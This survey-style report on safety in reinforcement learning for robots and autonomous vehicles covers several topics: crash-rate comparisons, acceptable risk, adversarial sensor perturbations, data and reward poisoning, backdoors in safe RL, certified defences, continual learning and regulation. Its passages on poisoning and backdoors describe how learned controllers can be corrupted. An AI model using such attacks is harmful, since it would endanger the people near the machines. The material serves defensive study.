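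The reduction in crashes relative to human drivers also varies by location. Waymo reports similar injury-crash rates for its vehicles in Phoenix and San Francisco, 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 1.95 and 6.71, so the reductions are 71% and 90%. In the IIHS study, which covers a wider range of crashes and calculates the human rate differently, the reduction is much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, 35% against 76%. Austin showed a 4% increase, though from a small sample (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

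These studies are good evidence that Waymo's vehicles have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets they serve. They provide much less evidence about driving in snow, which those cities almost never have, or on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. The totals also combine several years of changing software. There is no comparable evidence for other companies because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, rate studies are limited to operators that publish their mileage.

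### Acceptability as a social judgement

Measuring a system's risk perfectly does not settle whether it is safe, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Habli calls this a social question, not a technical one. It depends on who bears the risk, who benefits and what the alternatives are. A learning algorithm can minimise a measure of harm or keep it under a limit, but its data do not determine what the limit should be.

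Public reactions suggest that people do not judge autonomous vehicles by crash rates alone. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes helped to end two companies' programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

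Koopman and Widen illustrate why fewer deaths overall may not be enough by imagining an automated fleet that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If human drivers caused 100 deaths, 20 of them pedestrians, the automated fleet would cause 50, 40 of them pedestrians. The fleet would more easily meet a limit on total deaths, but many people would reject the fleet.

Supporters of formal definitions can reply that their methods, like a safety case, still require someone to judge how much harm is acceptable. That judgement sets the budget $\xi$ in a constrained Markov decision process and the probability $\delta$ in a chance constraint. Even a guarantee of no violations depends on what the designers put in the failure set and how slippery a floor they planned for. A constrained Markov decision process could also give pedestrian deaths a separate limit, once people agree that these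 deaths should have one.

This reply seems right, but the two approaches still differ. A safety case has to justify its limit to other people, while research papers often simply choose one, such as the 10% failure limit for the walking humanoid in Mestres and colleagues' experiments.

### Open challenges

Nobody has settled who should set the acceptable level of risk. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe", and that may be the company that wants to sell the vehicle. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use, with advance review like that for experiments on human subjects. In the US, the aviation regulator generally gets involved early in development, while the road-safety regulator more often gets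 involved near the end.

Testing can miss most hazards when each one is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 different hazards on the road, and a vehicle meets each one on average once in 100 million miles. It would then meet a hazard about every 10,000 miles, so a million miles of testing would reveal about 100 different hazards. Even if engineers fixed all of these, 99% of the hazards would remain, and the vehicle would meet a hazard almost as often as before. Koopman and Widen warn that if real hazards are distributed like this, developers may be unable to find enough of them before release.

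The third problem is to calculate a system's risk from tests of its parts. For the warehouse vehicle, the chance of injuring someone on a run is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{person in path}) \times \Pr(\text{camera misses}) \times \Pr(\text{backup fails}) \times \Pr(\text{injury}),$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Testing each part separately does not measure these conditional probabilities. If the camera misses 3% of people and the backup sensor fails 1% of the time, independent errors would leave 0.03% of people undetected. But if dust causes a third of the camera's misses and always disables the backup as well, the figure is about 1%, more than 30 times higher. Both parts could still pass their own tests.

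## Safety against an attacker

The failure rates that engineers measure in normal operation do not apply when someone attacks the system. Dust can disable a vehicle's camera and its backup sensor together by chance, but an attacker can disable both on purpose and can wait until a person is in the vehicle's path.

A guarantee that holds for random sensor errors can fail when an attacker chooses errors of the same size. Suppose each distance reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The average of 16 readings is then typically wrong by about 0.1 m, because the errors mostly cancel. If an attacker instead adds 0.4 m to every reading, the average is wrong by 0.4 m. A definition of safety against attack therefore has to state what the attacker can do.

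### Threat models

That statement is called a threat model. It covers the attacker's goal, the parts of the system they can change, the size of the changes, and what they know. For example, *Science of Safe AI* separates "white-box" attackers, who can see inside the model, from "black-box" attackers, who cannot. For a learning controller, the attacker may tamper with:

- **Sensor readings in use.** The vehicle is 4 m from the wall, but its policy receives a reading of 4.4 m. The true state is unchanged.
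- **Training data or feedback.** Someone edits the records of braking tests, or the rewards, before the system learns from them. This is known as poisoning.
- **Dynamics.** Someone pours oil on the floor, so the same braking command has less effect. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists this among the known ways to corrupt training, along with altered rewards and altered actions.

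The effect of poisoning also depends on when it happens. If an attacker tampers during data collection, one false step can affect the rest of the run, whereas edits to stored records affect only the edited steps (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, so that the policy behaves well until a particular signal appears. *PNAct* (2025) demonstrates backdoors in safe reinforcement learning. If the signal never appears in testing, even thousands of test runs will not expose the backdoor.

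### From average noise to every perturbation

Let $\nu(s)$ be the reading that the policy receives when the true state is $s$, and let $B_\varepsilon(s)$ be the set of readings within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. A limit on average cost can then take two forms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim \text{noise}}\big[J_c(\pi \circ \nu)\big] \le \xi \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_c(\pi \circ \nu) \le \xi \;\text{ for every } \nu \text{ with } \nu(s) \in B_\varepsilon(s).$$

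Here $\pi \circ \nu$ is the policy acting on altered readings. When the condition averages over noise, many harmless errors can outweigh a rare harmful one. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the version on the right, which does not average over noise. But $J_c$ is still an average over runs, so a policy that meets this condition may crash occasionally. A chance constraint can likewise require that a run be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every permitted $\nu$.

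Checking the attacker who raises the cost most is enough. But for a neural network, finding that attacker exactly may be impossible, and passing a test against a weaker attacker does not prove safety against the others.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also show why ordinary solutions are fragile. If breaking the limit would earn more reward and the choice of policies is flexible enough, the best policy goes right up to the limit. For example, the warehouse vehicle that brakes late on a random third of its runs averages exactly the 0.1 contacts it is allowed, so any attack that causes extra contacts puts it over the limit.

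A proven bound limits how much an attack can raise the cost, and it grows with $\varepsilon$ and with how sharply the policy reacts to its readings. The bound shows which factors matter, but it is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100. If altered readings can shift the policy's action probabilities by 1%, the bound permits an increase of about 980.

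A system can be insensitive to its readings and still be unsafe. For example, false readings do not affect a vehicle that always accelerates, but it still hits the wall every time.

### A smaller certified set

Suppose the vehicle's distance reading $\hat d$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The true distance could be as small as $\hat d - \varepsilon$, so a safety filter can certify a state only if

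$$\hat d - \varepsilon > \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the speed must stay below these limits:

| Distance reading | Limit with exact readings | Limit with errors up to 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4.9 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.8 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 1.3 m/s | No movement |

The margin has little effect far from the wall, but it rules out the last 40 cm. An attacker can also make the reading too short. At 4 m/s, a vehicle that is really 4.7 m away has room to stop, but if the reading is 4.3 m, the filter must treat the distance as 3.9 m and brake. The filter is sure to accept that speed only if the true distance is more than $4 + 2 \times 0.4 = 4.8$ m. Readings that are too short cause delays rather than crashes, but they could still stop a warehouse from working.

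A controller with no margin for error can let a system become unsafe. In a simulation in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a constant position error of 0.4 m took the system out of its safe set after three seconds. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a suitably robust controller keeps the original safe set invariant if errors are small enough. If errors are larger, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged set.

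More data can enlarge the certified set, as in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025), but it does not reduce an attacker's power over the sensors. If the attacker can also edit the data, the learned range for the deceleration might be 1.9–2.1 m/s² when the true value is 1.6, and the filter would certify states from which a crash is unavoidable.

### Experiments with altered readings

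Liu, Guo and colleagues tested simulated robots that had learned to keep their costs close to zero. The tasks were to run fast between two boundaries and to circle inside a safe region. The attacks changed each number in the robot's observation by at most 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones and four-legged robots. In robust training, the policies learned under attacks whose perturbations gradually grew.

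The table gives average costs per run under the most harmful of three attacks in each case. The last column compares rewards without an attack.

| Task | Cost, no attack | Cost under attack | Cost under attack after robust training | Change in reward from robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.02 | −10% |
| Drone, running | 0 | 79.0 | 13.5 | −24% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1.3 | 120.7 | 5.3 | −12% |
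| Car, circling | 1.3 | 89.2 | 9.0 | −40% |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 29.0 | 11.2 | −56% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.5 | 80.6 | 9.0 | −35% |

Training with random noise did not help the running car, whose cost under attack was still about 184. Because driving too fast earns more, the attacks also raised its reward from 561 to 625, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

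Robust training removed most of the added cost, but it did worse in later tests. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers that Liu, Guo and colleagues had released, using perturbations of up to 0.10, two to four times the earlier sizes. On the drone's running task, the controllers trained under attack or random noise had costs of 108 to 259, compared with 66 for the unprotected controller. A different defence, which penalises the policy for changing its actions when its readings change slightly, did better. Its best version cut the circling car's cost from 97 to 0.8. It also cut the running drone's cost to zero, but the drone's reward without an attack was about half that of the unprotected controller.

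This reverses the ranking in the original experiments, where training under attack was the better defence. Fan and colleagues tested only one controller per task and defence, so their ranking is uncertain too. The results do show that protection against one attack may not carry over to a stronger or different one.

Average cost can also understate the damage. In the drone's circling task, larger perturbations raised the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26. But they ended 94% of the runs early, up from 4%, and the shorter runs had a lower total cost.

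Fan and colleagues then tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Without access to the policy's internals, they altered the numbers that the robot's perception software passed to the policy. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It never left the track in five runs with random errors of the same maximum size, or in 20 runs with no attack. The contrast is large, although five runs is a small sample. Fan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the perception software, and they didn't show that someone could cause the same failures by altering what the camera sees.

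### What poisoned data can prove

Some methods design a controller directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without first fitting a model. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that altered records can make these methods produce a controller that destabilizes the physical system.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, ask what a designer can still guarantee. They assume a linear system, with some records in protected storage and others that an attacker may change in any way. They prove that:

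- no test on the stored data alone can reliably detect the attack,
- unprotected records cannot improve any worst-case guarantee, and
- the data cannot certify a hard constraint on a quantity whose records are unprotected.

The reason is that different systems can produce the same data. Suppose the warehouse's log shows that the vehicle stops within 4 m when braking from 4 m/s. The vehicle may in fact need 4 m, or it may need 5 m and the attacker may have altered the log. The problem remains even if we know that the attacker changed only a few kinds of record.

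Shinohara and colleagues also propose a way to recover. The controller starts with only the protected records and adds small random variations to its actions. Once it has enough varied live measurements, it can work out what the unprotected records should have been. This works only if the protected measurements are enough to determine the system's state and nobody has altered the live measurements. The controller can't enforce constraints on the unprotected quantities until the recovery is complete, so they advise protecting the records of every quantity that appears in a hard constraint.

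*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises which decision problems with a certain linear structure are vulnerable to altered rewards and which are intrinsically robust.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the threat model can do more than a stated amount of damage. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) uses smoothing, in which the policy adds normally distributed noise to each reading. This limits how much an attacker can alter the probabilities of different actions by making a small change to a reading.

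Li and colleagues describe a 2021 result that makes the simplest version easy to calculate. The worst attacker is no more harmful than one who spends the whole budget $\varepsilon$ on a single number in the first reading. This leaves two bell curves a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. If an outcome has probability $p$ without an attack and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Pr(\text{outcome under attack}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

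where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the outcome is a run without a violation, and the smoothed policy achieves it 99% of the time. The certified probability is 91% if $\varepsilon = \sigma$, 63% if $\varepsilon = 2\sigma$, and only 25% if $\varepsilon = 3\sigma$. More noise improves the certificate but makes the vehicle drive worse. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) similarly reports that certified returns drop rapidly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows.

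The attacker's budget here covers the whole run. With Euclidean distance, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.4$ m allows one error of 0.4 m, or an error of 4 cm in each of 100 readings. Liu, Guo and colleagues instead allow an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at every step, which makes the attacker much stronger for the same $\varepsilon$.

For poisoned data, Liu, Cullen and colleagues add noise during training so that no small group of records has much influence on the policy. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, their bound is

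$$J_r(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-\eta}\big(J_r(\text{clean}) - b\delta\big),$$

where $\eta$ and a small $\delta$ describe how much influence the altered records can have. On the Atari game Freeway, they certify that the reward falls by no more than 50% when an attacker alters 7.17% of the recorded runs. The earlier method they compare with could certify this only for 0.008%. With 976 recorded runs, 7.17% is about 70, while 0.008% is less than one. The noise also reduced the reward on clean data, from about 20 to between 16 and 17.

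These certificates cover rewards and, in some cases, individual actions, but not safety constraints. The same mathematics also gives an upper bound, which could support a limit on average cost. If an attacker has enough influence to halve the reward, the vehicle's average could rise from 0.1 wall contacts per run to about 0.2. The bound could not establish that the vehicle never hits the wall.

### Small perturbations and real interference

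Most of these results cover only attackers who make small changes to each input value. *Science of Safe AI* calls such threat models narrow and artificial, since practical perturbations come from rain, fog or deliberate changes to the scene. A poster that covers 5% of a camera image changes those pixels completely, so it exceeds a small per-pixel limit. Dimming the lights by a third also exceeds the limit, although it may be harmless. The limit does allow tiny, coordinated changes to every pixel, which someone in the aisle could hardly produce.

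The main reply to this objection is that a precise set of perturbations makes proofs possible, whereas nobody has a complete mathematical description of fog or of every possible poster. A policy that fails under small changes has also failed a minimal test. The objection is strong for cameras but weaker for the warehouse vehicle's distance and speed measurements, where a limit in metres has a clear physical meaning and a second sensor may be able to enforce it.

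### Open challenges

A realistic threat model needs evidence about what attackers can do. Engineers can measure a sensor's natural errors, but past errors do not limit what an attacker will try next. The workshop's participants noted that systems that withstand known attacks often fail against new ones. They also thought the poisoning of robots was underexplored and lacked benchmarks.

Poisoning is harder to handle when a system keeps learning after deployment. The certificates of Liu, Cullen and colleagues apply to a fixed set of records. A system that keeps learning collects new records with its current policy, so one successful attack can influence the data for every later update. Shinohara and colleagues' recovery method needs clean measurements. They leave simultaneous attacks on stored and live data, which remove those measurements, to future work.

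An attacker might also keep changing what is dangerous, for example by moving obstacles. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2009 proof that when an adversary controls the constraints completely, it is impossible to earn close to the best reward while also keeping violations low. Its own guarantees depend instead on the total amount of corruption. Limiting violations alone is possible in some settings. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves that total violation grows no faster than about the square root of time, even with adversarial constraints.

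Worst-case guarantees also reduce what a system can do. Li and colleagues found that training policies to be more risk-averse raised the certified reward at first, but eventually lowered it because the policies became too conservative. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that there may be no single policy that is best from every state when an attacker can alter the readings.

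Some caution improves safety with little loss of performance. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, cars that drove more slowly had no violations under perturbations of up to 0.10, and their reward was 7% to 15% lower. But the workshop's participants warned that exaggerating the worst case can make a system less safe. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard at every doubtful reading may avoid a wall but be hit from behind by a forklift.

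## Whether safety must hold during learning, and whether it survives further learning

If only the finished policy has to be safe, a vehicle can hit a virtual wall 5,000 times in training and still count as safe, provided it never hits a real one. Many researchers, including Curcio and colleagues, accept this standard because simulated crashes harm nobody. In the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Puze Liu objects that simulators miss some real-world variation, so policies trained in them fail in situations nobody foresaw, and the robot can't improve afterwards. Liu wants robots to keep learning as they work, which requires the learning itself to be safe.

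Both sides accept crashes in simulation, but they disagree about whether simulators or recorded data can produce a policy good enough that the physical machine never needs to learn.

### Guarantees during training and after it

The survey by Wachi and colleagues marks an algorithm with a T if it guarantees safety during training, and with a C if it guarantees safety after convergence, when the policy has stopped changing. Counting the marks for each kind of constraint gives:

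| Constraint | Neither | C only | T only | T and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost, learning by acting | 12 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected total cost, learning from recorded data | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint chance constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Expected cost at each step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Almost-sure total cost | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

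CPO and the standard Lagrangian methods are among the 12 algorithms in the first row that have neither mark. Algorithms that limit cost at every step usually have both marks, but they need prior knowledge, such as a safe starting policy.

The three algorithms with only a T learn from recorded data and never act during training, so their training is safe by default, but the resulting policy has no guarantee. Sauté RL, which tracks its remaining budget, has only a C. It is guaranteed to stay within the budget eventually but may exceed it while learning.

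### The air-hockey experiment

Liu's evidence for learning on the physical machine includes a robot arm that learned to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal:

| Stage | Success rate | Hitting speed |
|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 86% | 0.92 m/s |
| On the robot, with no further training | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| On the robot, after 3,000 training runs | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

Training on the robot took about 24 hours, with a second robot replacing the puck after each shot. The hitting speed hardly changed, so the transferred policy probably hit the puck hard enough but aimed badly.

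Success here means scoring, which doesn't measure safety, since an arm can miss every shot while respecting all its limits or push a joint too far while scoring. The figures are good evidence that simulation alone was not enough for this task, but they don't show that the transferred policy was dangerous or that the 3,000 training runs were free of violations. The drop is also not universal, since the humanoid and drone policies of Mestres and colleagues ran on physical robots without further training.

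The paper behind the talk, *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), explains how the arm can explore without hitting the table. The method, ATACOM, adds a slack variable $\mu$ to each constraint $k(s) \le 0$ to measure the remaining room:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

Together, these equations define a surface, and the learner chooses only movements along it. Close to a limit, $\mu$ is nearly zero, and the part of the action that would move the arm toward the limit nearly vanishes. The controller also corrects for drift and pulls the system back to the surface after small deviations. The arm had 21 constraints: 14 joint limits, five limits on the mallet's position, and two that kept the rest of the arm off the table.

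ATACOM needs a model of the arm's motion. If the model's error is bounded, the proof guarantees only that the system stays near the surface, so violations are possible but limited in size. The paper tested the effect of model error in simulation by giving ATACOM a wrong value for the arm's maximum speed. With the right value, 0.1% of training runs contained a violation, mainly because of tracking errors and a control rate of only 50 decisions a second. Overestimating the speed led to more violations because the arm couldn't carry out the commands, while underestimating it generally led to fewer violations but slower shots.

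Air hockey is an unusually favourable case for learning on hardware because all 21 constraints concern only the arm, which engineers can model well. Scoring also depends on how the puck moves, but a wrong model of the puck can spoil a shot without causing a violation. For the warehouse vehicle, however, the uncertain quantity is floor friction, which determines whether it can stop.

The paper's results were worse when safety depended on things outside the robot's control. In one simulation, a simple hand-written policy steered a robot among ten obstacles that could move as fast as it did. The robot reached its target in time without a collision in 90% of runs when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities. The success rate fell to 64% when it estimated their velocities from noisy positions, and to 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

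Learning the constraints themselves is harder still. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends ATACOM to do this, but reports that training on physical robots remains difficult because the robot has to visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe. Liu describes this as a trade-off between knowledge and safety. Engineers who know both the constraints and the dynamics can make exploration safe, while those who know neither can aim only for a safe final policy. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more recent extension, evaluated on three simulated tasks.

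### Training with and without the filter

Safety during training does not imply safety afterwards. Suppose the warehouse vehicle trains behind a safety filter that always brakes in time. The learner may find that the best policy is to drive at full speed and leave the braking to the filter. The vehicle then commits no violations in training, but without the filter it would hit the wall on every run. Conversely, a policy that crashed thousands of times in training may drive safely afterwards.

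Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares two ways to combine a filter with learning. The filters come from ModelPlex, a method that turns a safety proof into checks that run on the machine. Engineers first prove a statement of the form

$$P \rightarrow [\alpha]\,Q,$$

which means that if $P$ is true at the start, then $Q$ is true after every possible run of the system $\alpha$. For the vehicle, $P$ could be that the distance to the wall exceeds the stopping distance, and $Q$ that the vehicle has not touched the wall. ModelPlex derives two monitors from the proof:

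- The controller monitor acts as a safety filter and blocks any proposed action that the proof doesn't allow.
- The model monitor checks whether the measured motion agrees with the model.

Platzer illustrates the model monitor with a bouncing ball. A proof can be correct for a ball that loses no speed when it bounces, but a real ball loses speed and so violates the monitor.

As with other safety filters, engineers don't have to verify the learned policy itself, which would often be impractical. Platzer estimates that listing every decision of one aircraft collision-avoidance system would have taken about half a trillion cases.

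In "sandboxed execution", the policy trains without monitors, and engineers add them for deployment. This is simple, but the deployed policy then acts in conditions that were absent from training. Suppose a vehicle has learned to drive at 4 m/s until it is 4.2 m from a wall and then brake fully. Engineers add a filter that assumes a deceleration of only 1.6 m/s². On a dry floor, where the true value is 2 m/s², the filter starts braking at 5 m, and by 4.6 m the vehicle has slowed to 3.8 m/s. In training it always travelled at 4 m/s at that distance, so the policy's next proposal is hard to predict. The filter still prevents a collision, but the vehicle may jerk or stop too early.

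In its delivery-vehicle example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* mentions a late addition of this kind as a possible remedy if tests of the whole system reveal crashes. Engineers who choose it would have to repeat the performance tests with the filter in place.

In "sandboxed learning", the monitors are active from the start. They immediately flag actions that could have dangerous consequences, so the learner doesn't have to trace a later crash back to its cause. Platzer reports that this speeds up learning considerably. But the learner may come to rely on the monitors, and it can't discover good behaviour outside the region the proof covers. Platzer suggests letting it explore that behaviour in simulation.

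Engineers can avoid the first problem by keeping the same filter in deployment. The guarantee then covers the policy and the filter together, for as long as the filter's model matches the real machine.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

A system that keeps learning in use has no final policy to certify. Suppose the warehouse updates its vehicles' policy every night. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs of one fixed policy without a failure. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day would need a month to complete them, and by then the policy will have changed 30 times. A proof about a particular neural network also stops applying when training changes its weights.

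Some test evidence survives if the update rarely changes what the vehicle does. Engineers can take recorded runs of the old policy and check whether the new one would have chosen the same action in every state. If the two differ somewhere in a fraction $q$ of runs, then under the same conditions

$$\Pr(\text{new policy fails}) \le \Pr(\text{old policy fails}) + q,$$

because runs under the two policies are identical until the first different action. This works best for policies that choose from a short list of actions. A network that outputs an exact braking rate will differ slightly from its predecessor on almost every run, so $q$ will be close to 1 and the bound will be useless.

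A filter's guarantee is more durable because it holds for any proposed action. It survives nightly changes to the policy as long as the filter stays the same and its model remains accurate. But if the system also updates the model, each update can introduce an error into the filter.

Platzer describes a way to learn safely which of several candidate models is correct. The system allows an action only if the monitors for all the candidates accept it, and it discards a candidate when its predictions turn out to be wrong. Suppose a vehicle's deceleration could be 1.2, 1.6 or 2 m/s². From 4 m/s, it must initially allow 6.7 m to stop. Once a braking test rules out 1.2 m/s², it needs to allow only 5 m. The method is safe as long as the correct model is still among the candidates. If the floor later becomes slippery, the vehicle may already have discarded the model that is now correct.

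### Experiments on safe continual learning

Continual learning means learning through a series of changing conditions. Its main difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a learner loses its ability to handle old conditions as it adapts to new ones. For example, the warehouse vehicle might drive badly on dry floors after a month on wet ones.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extend the constrained Markov decision process to cover this. They call each set of conditions a task. While the system learns the current task, its policy $\pi$ must also satisfy, for every earlier task $\kappa$,

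$$J_r^{\kappa}(\pi) \ge J_r^{\kappa}(\pi_\kappa^*) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_c^{\kappa}(\pi) \le d^{\kappa}.$$

Here $\pi_\kappa^*$ is the best policy found for task $\kappa$, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward, and $d^\kappa$ is the limit on average cost. The cost limit also applies to the current task.

In tests on three simulated benchmarks, existing methods generally failed to stay safe and avoid forgetting at the same time, and two new methods by Coursey and colleagues eased the conflict only partly. In the first benchmark, a running robot must stay below 3.2 m/s, and every million time steps it loses a leg or has one restored. The second does the same with a many-legged robot. In the third, an arm does household tasks near a coffee mug that it must not tip over.

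The conflict also appears in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), which compares CPO with PPO plus elastic weight consolidation, a method that reduces forgetting by penalising changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The modified PPO forgot less than CPO but heavily violated the speed limit. A plausible explanation is that running fast is part of how the agent earns reward in this task, so preserving what it learned earlier also preserves its speed.

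Coursey and colleagues' setting is easier than real use because the learner knows when conditions change and the safety limit applies only to average cost. They point out that if all violations were banned, the system could never forget any behaviour that safety depends on.

A system can also try to anticipate changes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, argues that fixed constraints can become obsolete and purely reactive filters may intervene too late. The method, LILAC+, forecasts how conditions will change and adjusts the constraints in advance. It also estimates whether the policy can adapt fast enough to stay safe, and makes the vehicle more cautious if not. In a simulated motorway-merging task, it caused fewer violations than a method with fixed constraints while earning a competitive reward. These results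 depend on good estimates of the current conditions, because a vehicle that mistakes ice for a dry road would adjust its constraints in the wrong direction.

### How regulators treat systems that change

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, but a product that keeps learning changes after approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance therefore distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Learned AI fits existing approval practice much better, because engineers can test the version that will fly.

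Under December 2024 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects on benefit and risk. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new submission. The maker of an insulin pump could retrain its dosing algorithm this way, but a change outside the plan may need fresh review.

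The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess machinery in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement. A learning policy behind a fixed filter might avoid the independent assessment because the filter performs the safety function, though this would depend on the design.

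The FDA's approach is the closest to continual learning, but it covers only planned changes, not whatever the system learns. A similar plan for the warehouse's nightly updates would have to specify how much the policy may change and which tests each new version must pass.

### Measurements that would settle the disagreement

The most direct test would give two groups of identical robots the same task. One group would use a policy trained only in simulation, and the other would continue training on the physical machine behind a filter. Researchers would then count violations in both training and deployment. Suppose training on the machine takes $n$ runs with a violation rate of $p_{\text{train}}$, and reduces the rate in deployment from $p_{\text{sim}}$ to $p_{\text{real}}$. It prevents more violations than it causes once the number of deployment runs exceeds

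$$m = \frac{n\,p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}}.$$

If 3,000 training runs cause three violations and reduce the later violation rate from 0.2% to 0.05%, the training will, on average, have prevented as many violations as it caused after 2,000 later runs. This comparison makes sense for scraped paint, but many people would reject the trade for injuries even if the total fell, so researchers should also report how severe each violation was.

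Testing the policy in simulation with the filter switched off would show how much of the safety comes from the policy itself. Counting the filter's interventions in normal use would also help, because a learner that relies on the filter will trigger it often.

To assess a system that keeps learning, researchers would need to record violations while it is still adapting and retest each update under all the earlier conditions, in addition to measuring the final violation rate. They would also need far more runs than most robot experiments provide, since even 10,000 deployment runs per policy would yield only about 20 violations at a rate of 0.2% and five at 0.05%.

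## Whether unsafe outcomes can be specified in advance

Definitions built on constraints assume that someone can write down the failure set or the cost. This is easy for a vehicle that must not touch a wall. It is much harder for the robot that spills water in *Science of Safe AI*, because the harm depends on whether the spill happens in a laboratory or in the home of a person who needs assistance. The robot's movements can be identical in both places, so no condition on the movements alone can distinguish the two spills.

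In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints of this kind, which they consider hard to list exhaustively. For example, a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, and a person with a nut allergy must not get peanuts. Context can also change whether an action is acceptable. A demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, but a robot butler clearing the table may not pick one up.

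Designers could add the context to the state. If $c$ describes the surroundings, the failure set becomes $\{(x, c) \mid g(x, c) < 0\}$, and the two spills are different states. This works in principle, so the disagreement is mainly about whether it is practical. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a room give more than a million possible contexts, and the robot has to recognise which one it is in.

### Rules with order and conditions

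Temporal logic, the language behind shields, lets designers write one rule for many situations. A rule for the warehouse vehicle might be

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{person} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\big(v \le 0.5 \;\,\mathbf{U}\;\, \text{clear}\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$ means "at some point in the next two seconds", and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". In words, whenever a person is in the aisle, the vehicle must slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds and go no faster until the aisle is clear.

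The standard "until" in this formula is a mistake. It requires the aisle to become clear eventually, so if a worker never leaves, the vehicle breaks the rule however slowly it drives. A weak "until" removes that requirement. The time limit also assumes a dry floor. Slowing from 4 m/s takes 1.75 seconds at a deceleration of 2 m/s², but about 2.2 seconds on the dusty floor.

The logic doesn't define "person", so perception software has to decide whether someone crouching behind a box counts as one. The workshop's participants say that how to write rules about such semantic inputs is an open problem, as is how to design languages that can combine absolute and statistical requirements.

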